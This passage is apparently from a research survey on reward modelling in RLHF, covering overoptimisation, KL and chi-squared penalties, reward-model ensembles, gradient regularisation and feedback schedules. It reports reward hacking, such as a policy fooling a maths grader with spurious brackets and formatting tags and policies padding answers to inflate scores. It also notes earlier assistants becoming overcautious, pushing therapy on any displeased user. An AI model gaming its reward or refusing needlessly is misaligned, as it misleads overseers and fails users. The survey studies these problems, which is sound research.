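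With a KL penalty, the more accurate reward model may not produce the better policy even after long training, although the less accurate one scores the wrong answer higher on a tenth of the prompts. If β is 0.1 and the accurate model scores the right answer 0.02 above the wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(0.02/0.1), or about 1.2. Starting from even odds, it then gives the right answer only 55% of the time.

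Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this example, but it would also enlarge the reward model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues observed that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a policy's responses to the same prompt, particularly late in training, when the responses become more alike. If random errors in the scores are larger than the real differences, a training method that stretches small gaps will reinforce some responses largely at random. Their method updates part of the reward model during training and includes a term that spreads out the scores. Removing this term lowered a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 34.5% to 32.3%.

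The spread of scores also depends on the policy. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so different policies can need different reward models. Razin and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can identify the best reward model for training if it measures only accuracy or ignores which policy will be trained.

### Using a reward model to find its own failures

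Many of these errors persist because the training data contain no examples that would correct them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to generate such examples. REFORM looks for good responses that the reward model scores low and bad responses that it scores high.

To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write responses of the preferred kind. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most probable next tokens, choosing one that keeps the reward-model score low and the text coherent. The response should still be good because every token was one the policy was likely to produce. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

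A generated response counts as a failure if the reward model wrongly ranks it above or below the other response in the original pair. REFORM pairs each failure with that other response, labels the pair correctly, and trains a new reward model on the original and new pairs together. It uses only the 5% of comparisons that the original model fits best, because earlier work suggested that these influence training the most. Each comparison can yield two new pairs, so the datasets grew by about 10%. A set of Anthropic comparisons grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas an earlier method that recombines existing responses needed 340,296.

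Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for the REFORM models than for ordinary reward models, although capitalisation was an exception. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance. Policies trained with the REFORM models were as readable as before and, according to an AI judge, slightly less harmful.

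The method can't find every failure, and it doesn't explain the ones it finds. It also depends on the generated responses really being good or bad. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked this for the study, but no person did, and the policies that wrote the responses had learned what "good" means from the same comparisons as the reward model. If the accurate responses in those comparisons were always long, the policy might never write the short, accurate response that would expose the problem. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest asking raters to judge the generated responses before adding them to the data.

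## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned reward?

Overoptimisation is when the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation has two main causes. First, choosing responses for their high scores also selects responses that the reward model overrates. Second, training moves the policy towards responses unlike any that raters compared, where the reward model's errors tend to be larger.

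### Quality plus luck

Suppose a response's true quality is 1, 2 or 3, and the reward model's error is −1, 0 or +1. All nine combinations are equally likely, so the errors average zero. The score is the sum of the two:

| Score | Ways to get it (quality and error) | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 + 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 + 0, 2 + 1 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3 − 1, 2 + 0, 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 |
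| 1 | 2 − 1, 1 + 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 − 1 | 1 | −1 |

A developer who keeps only the responses that score 4 gets the best ones, but the quality of each is one point below its score. A response that scores one point higher is only half a point better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for quality and error that are independent and normally distributed:

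expected quality = score × V(quality) / ( V(quality) + V(error) )

Here V is the variance, and both quality and score are measured from their averages. If errors vary as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If the variance of the errors is four times that of quality, the share falls to a fifth.

Luck of this kind makes the score overstate quality, but expected quality still always rises with the score. Selecting harder therefore never lowers expected quality, so this luck can't explain why quality eventually falls.

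### Responses that nobody compared

Answer length is one example of how quality can fall while the score rises. If raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words and the longer one was usually better, a reward model fitted to their choices might add half a point for every 100 words. As the policy's answers grow from 150 words to 300, the score and the quality both rise. Beyond 300 words, the score keeps rising at the same rate, but readers start to lose patience. The data contained no answers that long, so no comparison could have corrected the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention seeing this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

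Gao and colleagues also describe a case in which the policy actively manipulates the reward model. They didn't expect to see this in their own experiments because they thought their 2022 models were too weak, but they warned that the trends they measured might break down with more capable models.

### The rise and fall, measured

Tracking true quality throughout training would take very many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and used the gold one to check the results.

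They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does change which responses come out, and the resulting KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

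In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0 for the initial policy. The researchers fitted α and β to each set of experiments, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it.

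To see what the best-of-n curve implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values:

| Responses per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

Sampling sixteen responses already gives about 80% of the greatest possible gain. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take 200 billion responses to a prompt, which nobody will sample. Reinforcement learning lacks this practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so ordinary training can move the policy far from where it started.

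In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed much more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

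The best-of-n formula has better support than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. They preferred the reinforcement learning formula because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, but it can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

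Larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimization. As reward model size increased, β fell smoothly while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get. Training on more comparisons also helped. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

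Anthropic researchers had reported a related pattern earlier in 2022. During their training runs, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the KL divergence. They explained that while the policy is still close to its starting point, the reward grows in proportion to the change in the policy, but the KL divergence grows with the square of that change.

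The learned reward model's score can be misleading. It rises almost linearly in d, while the gold score rises less steeply at first and then bends downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in initial slopes to luck and most of the bend to unfamiliar responses.

### What a KL penalty can do

Developers usually add the KL penalty to prevent this. But when Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty scored higher on the small reward model but showed no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

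Stopping early can still help a great deal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and measured its gold score with a larger one. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, which compared policies at the same distance from the start. A penalty stops the policy from moving too far, but it may not improve the responses at a given distance.

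How well a KL limit protects quality also depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become less likely as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 points if it behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes a response that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that the reference policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, the reference policy writes such a response once in a billion attempts, and the new policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.15. A policy that instead produces errors of at least a million points, once in 100,000 responses, also gains at least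 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The same gain therefore requires less KL divergence when the errors are larger and rarer. Nearly all of the policy's responses stay the same, so their average quality need not improve.

With light-tailed errors, where the chance is e^(−t), either version would require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

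They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a chat model looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring strings of tokens found little to exploit. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 but raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search can't rule out heavy tails because it covered a tiny part of the possible text, but they don't seem to be the usual cause of overoptimisation.

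Kwa and colleagues suggest that the assumption of independence fails instead. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its errors on ordinary ones, within one standard deviation of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. Among responses that score above 4, overrated ordinary ones outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. However high a developer sets the threshold, the responses that pass it are of ordinary quality on average.

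### A limit that reacts to rare responses

Laidlaw and colleagues start from something that developers can hope to achieve, a reward model whose scores correlate with true quality on the reference policy's responses. They prove a minimum for how much the trained policy improves:

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in score − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Each gain is measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the trained policy's responses. With r = 0.8, a score gain of 0.9 at a χ² of 1 guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.38. A score gain of 1.1 at a χ² of 4 does not guarantee any quality gain, because the minimum is below zero.

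Chi-squared (χ²) divergence is far more sensitive than KL divergence to responses that the reference policy would almost never write. If training makes a response a million times as probable, that response counts as 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million) in the KL average, but as nearly a million in the χ² average. A policy trained with a χ² penalty therefore can't make much use of such responses without being heavily penalized.

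In the language-model test, replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty raised the gold score from 16.81 to 16.94. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27, so the test is stronger evidence for having some limit than for preferring either penalty.

The stronger results came from tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices, but over time it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on individual choices did not improve on the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty that limited how far the resulting situations could differ raised true reward most of the way to the level reached by training on it directly. The two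 kinds of limit are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but not for a system that uses tools or holds a long conversation, where a KL penalty on each choice may fail to prevent similar drift.

### Several reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates a response by chance, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

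combined score = average − λ · variance

Suppose the five models score one response 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 5.8, and all score another 1.5. The first response has the higher average, 2.0, because of one outlier. But its lowest score is 0.9, and its combined score with λ = 0.5 is 0.19, so both cautious methods rank the second response higher.

The team used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and flipped 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% without noise. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods didn't. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation and needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty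 of 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's performance.

Running several reward models takes more compute than running one, but the models can share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one model with three separate output layers, which also reduced overoptimisation compared with ordinary PPO.

An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the later training on comparisons. Even the more varied ensembles still had some failures, because every member made similar errors. Consistent with this, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one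 that suits the members' average reward, which removes independent errors but not a shared bias. If longer answers won every comparison, for example, five reward models may all favour length, and even their lowest score for a padded answer will be too high.

### The cost of pessimism

Cautious training can also discard good responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of preparing for an unreliable reward model. Worst-case training judges a policy by its reward under the least favourable scores that are still plausible. The paper's own method judges it by regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would under those same scores.

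Suppose a reward model gives three possible responses scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the true scores can differ from these by 2 points in total. Worst-case training subtracts twice the probability of the policy's most common response from the policy's expected score, so the best policy splits its probability equally between the top two responses. The regret method gives the top response 75% and the next one 25%, which makes more use of the reward model's ranking. If that ranking is right, this policy has higher true quality than the equal split, even when the sizes of the gaps between scores are wrong.

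During training, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes, and the allowance for error grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers tested it on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the judge. GRPO, in this table, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt:

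| Method | Highest gold gain during training |
|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case training | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse here than plain PPO, which seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results. This may be partly because Coste and colleagues compared scores at the end of training, after optimizing against the single reward model had made the policy worse, while this table shows each method at its best point in training. A developer who could reliably identify that point would have less need for an ensemble. The researchers also used the gold judge to choose their method's settings, which developers can't do when the real judges are people.

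### Avoiding sharp peaks

A small change in a response, such as an odd bit of formatting, can sometimes cause a large jump in its score. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such jumps are often mistakes, because true quality seldom changes so abruptly. Their method subtracts a penalty based on the gradient, a measure of how steeply the average reward changes when training adjusts the policy's parameters slightly:

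average reward − γ · (size of the gradient)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy can move far from the reference policy as long as it settles where the reward is fairly flat. When the researchers checked a training run against a gold reward model, the training reward model predicted the gold model's choices better at points where the gradient was small.

They first got this effect indirectly by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to a gold reward model. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same best policy as a weaker KL penalty, but no fixed penalty did as well in practice, so the path a policy takes during training can matter as well as how far it moves. Resets did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had a win rate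 of 82.5%.

The team then tried the gradient penalty on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preferences and judging the results:

| Training method | Win rate, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

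The gap was wider when a small language model graded school maths answers. Without a penalty, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the unpenalised model learned to fool the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The gradient grew as this began, so developers might use it as a warning sign.

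The mathematical argument assumes that responses vary continuously, which text does not, and that the true reward has no sudden jumps. It also covers only sharp errors. A reward model that favours length by the same modest amount everywhere could have a broad, flat region of overrated answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might steer a policy into such a region, though they didn't see this in their experiments.

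Huang and colleagues' method updates part of the reward model during training and gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations. It raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The updates treat the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as preferred and rejected, so they add no new human judgements. Correcting a mistake that the reward model makes consistently would require new human labels.

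### From simulated judges to people

Most of these figures come from models used in place of people, and a gold reward model has errors of its own. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a policy directly on theirs because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows the problem on a small scale. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

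Simulated tests probably understate some of the difficulties of training against a learned reward. A gold reward model and the smaller ones often come from similar language models, so they may share mistakes, and a shared mistake doesn't show up as a loss of quality. The random label flips that Coste and colleagues added imitate raters' slips and disagreements, but not a bias most raters share. Researchers can also query the gold model as often as they like to find the best penalty or stopping point, while developers would have to pay people for each check.

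In the 2022 Anthropic project, crowd-workers liked the models better as training went on, but their preferences didn't match what the reward model's rising scores predicted. Some earlier versions had also become overcautious about harm, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The rise and fall is therefore likely to carry over to human judges, but there is little reason to expect the same peak or the same ranking of remedies with different raters and much larger models.

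Even frequent checks by people would find only the point in training where their approval peaks, which may not be where the answers are most often correct. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters' approval rose during training although the answers were hardly more often correct. A perfect simulation of those raters would have shown the same rise.

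## How much human feedback is needed, and when should it be collected?

A reward model fitted to more comparisons is harder to overoptimise, but each further improvement takes many more comparisons than the one before. Which policy generated the responses also affects how useful the comparisons are, so the same number can help more or less depending on when developers collect them.

### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

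Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out the most that a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible responses. The quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of the pool relevant. Raters make M comparisons. The policy can then move up to a KL divergence of K from a reference policy that chooses without regard to quality. Its average gain in quality is at most

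σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

So either the KL budget or the amount of data sets the limit, whichever is smaller.

The proof treats them separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of that quantity's exponential under the old policy. Applied to t times a response's quality above the mean, where t is any positive number, this gives

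t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ, leaves a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The proof bounds the effect of the data by counting the responses that people have compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average no more than 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the rest of the pool, so choosing a response from there brings no expected gain over an average one. The policy therefore can't do better than the best relevant response that someone has compared. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the other half of the formula. The extra 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

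If every response is relevant (p = 1) and the KL budget is ample, the ceiling rises like this:

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain | KL divergence at which the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 |

Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by 38%. Best-of-n sampling has diminishing returns for the same reason. The best of a million draws is only a little better than the best of a thousand.

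In this model, developers can bring the gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling as the data and the KL budget grow. With M comparisons, they could pick about √(2M) responses (1,414 for a million comparisons) and have raters compare every pair. That gives a full ranking, from which the policy takes the best relevant response. The same holds if raters make random errors according to the Bradley-Terry model, although it may take more comparisons.

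Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should set the KL budget near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. This advice is hard to apply directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

### Testing the formula

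To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, instead of human raters, to label pairs of responses. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, they made 300 pairs of responses from a small language model. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and used each one for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest gain at any n up to 8,192, using the 70-billion-parameter model to measure it.

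With reward models of 0.6 billion parameters, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M and 80.3% for a curve in √M. But a curve in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the √(log M) curve when the researchers added random errors to the labels. The square root improved the fit more clearly with larger reward models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), as long as the labels had no errors.

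The choice between the two curves matters mainly beyond the range tested. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500. Another thousandfold increase would add 85% of the gain from that first increase if the square-root curve is right, or 111% if the plain logarithm is right. A developer would need 300 million comparisons to find out which is correct.

The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the explanation. In the theory, a policy gains nothing by choosing a response that nobody has compared, but in the experiment the reward model picked out good responses to the test prompts even though all of them were new to it, because it had generalised from the comparisons. The theory represents this kind of generalisation only through the share p. The measured qualities weren't normally distributed either, but the formula still fitted.

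Nobody has run the same test with human raters or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The closest human evidence comes from an older paper from the Anthropic project mentioned in earlier sections. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the accuracy of reward models fitted to crowdworkers' choices rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This also suggests quickly shrinking returns, although a reward model's accuracy isn't the same as the quality of the resulting policy.

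The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs before raters judge any of them. In practice, developers can train a policy on the raters' first judgments and then ask raters about its new outputs.

### Comparisons that go out of date

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. A program supplied about 5,000 of them for each Atari game. In Pong, where each player tries to get the ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player misses the ball constantly and seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points but few successful shots to learn from.

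In their normal set-up, the researchers spread the comparisons over the whole run but asked for more of them early on. For Atari, they collected 500 from the untrained policy. After that, the rate of questions was roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of frames played. The rate had therefore halved after 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones counted for enough. Real contractors didn't keep to this schedule. The researchers suspected that bursts of answers about one narrow stage of play were part of the reason human feedback did worse than the program's on some games.

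Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that even a large set of early comparisons is not enough in general to keep a reward model the best fit as the policy changes. The model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the closest fit for the responses in the data. When the policy changes, its responses change too, and a different fit becomes the closest.

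For example, suppose the quality of an answer with L hundred words is 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for every 100 words. The starting policy writes answers of 100 and 200 words, with qualities of 5 and 8, so the best fit is +3 per 100 words, however many comparisons of these answers people make. Later the policy writes answers of 400 and 500 words, with qualities of 8 and 5, and the best fit to those would be −3.

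New comparisons of the current policy's responses would fix this, but collecting them takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit the reward model to the old comparisons with new weights. For each response, they divide its current probability by its probability when the raters saw it, and the comparison's weight is the product of the two ratios. A comparison counts nine times as much as before if both responses have become three times as probable, and a quarter as much if both have become half as probable. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, policies trained this way did better than ones trained with standard PPO or DPO.

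The method needs old data that contain some responses like the new ones. It couldn't help in the example above because nobody had compared a long answer. If only a few comparisons resemble what the policy writes now, they get most of the weight, so any mistakes in them can have a large effect on the result.

### Weekly refits

Bai and colleagues instead collected new comparisons about once a week by having crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies. Each time, they added the comparisons to the existing data and trained new reward models and policies on all of it. They worried that reinforcement learning would make a policy's responses more alike, leaving raters with few differences to judge, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

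Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to one trained only on the earlier data. But the newer models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, models that used a reward model to select the best of several responses, and the weekly updated policies. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

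This is the best evidence on timing from human raters, although it comes from one pair of training runs and covers only helpfulness. It also shows that the benefit doesn't depend on updating the policy while comparisons are being collected. Both policies learned from finished datasets, and the difference was that one dataset included better responses.

Better responses are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices between the early models' responses, 70% between the selected responses and 67% between responses from the weekly updated policies. So although later comparisons cover the responses that matter most, each one may be less reliable.

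### Four schedules compared

The Google DeepMind study by Asghari and colleagues includes the most direct comparison of schedules. All four of the schemes below started from the same 9-billion-parameter policy, and the same simulated rater answered the questions:

| Scheme | Which policy writes the responses | When the reward model and policy change | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting policy | once, after all the choices are in | at random |
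| Periodic | the latest policy | every 25,600 choices, when both are retrained from their starting points on all the data so far | at random |
| Online | the current policy | slightly, after every 64 choices | at random from 16 responses |
| Online with chosen questions | the current policy | slightly, after every 64 choices | the pair from the 16 whose outcome is most uncertain |

Refitting more often helps, but the periodic scheme starts each refit from scratch, so shorter intervals require more computation. The online schemes avoid this by adjusting the existing models.

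All three alternatives did much better than the offline scheme. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the online scheme with chosen questions matched what the offline scheme achieved with 200,000. The periodic scheme would not have reached its first refit by then.

The researchers also project that a million choices in their best scheme would be worth a billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This comes from fitting a curve of the form

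win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each scheme, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They had 200,000 training prompts, so for the offline scheme the projection reaches 5,000 times beyond the data. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices to a 1,000-fold gain at a million means that every doubling of the choices in the best scheme has to be worth about 4.5 times as many offline. A small error in the fitted constants would change the answer enormously.

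Even the tenfold gain has causes besides timing. The offline scheme trained the policy on random pairs of its responses, while the online schemes also used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses and included in the update the small constant that keeps performance from collapsing. Without that constant, online training improved the policy for a while before performance collapsed. Stopping earlier or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The team developed every scheme by trial and error, and an offline scheme with some of the same improvements might have narrowed the gap.

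The simulated rater also judged the results, and unlike a person, it never got tired or misread a response. Using a simulator also avoids a practical difficulty, since real raters would have to answer each batch of 64 questions before training could continue.

### Which pairs to ask about

The fourth scheme uses 100 small networks attached to the reward model, each of which estimates how likely the rater is to prefer one response over the other. The rater compares the pair on which these estimates vary most, which isn't necessarily a close call. If all the estimates are 50%, the networks already predict an even split among raters, and another answer would add little information. But when the estimates range from 20% to 80%, at least some of them must be wrong, and an answer helps to show which.

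One prompt asked whether a sentence about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between these can show only which wording they prefer. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The 2017 system also chose pairs by disagreement, which sometimes worked worse than choosing them at random. Later results are also mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that using uncertainty estimates to choose pairs matched or beat fixed methods of building a dataset, with as little as a sixth of the comparisons. The two selection methods it introduces favour pairs in which one response seems much better than the other.

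By contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting which comparisons to collect when they used DPO with the policy's latest responses. Their method picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It took about 20 times as long per round as random choice and did not improve win rates. They suggest that when a capable model writes several responses to a prompt, almost any pair is informative enough. The one clear benefit came in safety training, where a 2-billion-parameter model sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs, losing an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard ability tests, but lost almost nothing when trained on selected pairs.

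These findings don't strictly contradict the DeepMind result. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and had no separate reward model whose uncertainty they could measure. AI models supplied the labels in their study too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which studies simulated control tasks, also used artificial labels in its main tests, but one test used real choices from crowdworkers. In that test, none of the methods did better with selected pairs than with random ones. The paper's method was designed for a single consistent rater. When many raters disagree, some of the uncertainty that looks useful may come from differences between people, which another answer won't resolve.

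Uncertainty alone is also not enough for choosing questions, because a reward model can be very unsure about responses the policy will never need. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) add a preference for strong candidates. On a small mathematical test problem with simulated choices, weighting uncertainty and strength equally required the fewest questions.

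The opposite danger is that raters never see a good response because the policy hardly ever writes it. Suppose a policy gives an unusual but excellent answer once in 10,000 responses. In 20,000 comparisons of random pairs, raters would see it about four times. If they reject it once or twice early on, training may make it ten times rarer, and raters will probably not see it again. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to prevent this by adding a training bonus for responses that differ from those in past comparisons. The bonus shrinks as similar comparisons accumulate. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods, although their proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum of known features.

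### Does refitting stop overoptimisation?

Each refit corrects the reward model on responses that the policy has recently learned to write. The policy can then learn to write others that the new reward model overrates, so it isn't obvious that repeated refitting ever makes the reward model accurate on the policy's current responses.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it, with a very weak KL penalty.

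In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After refitting, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tried.

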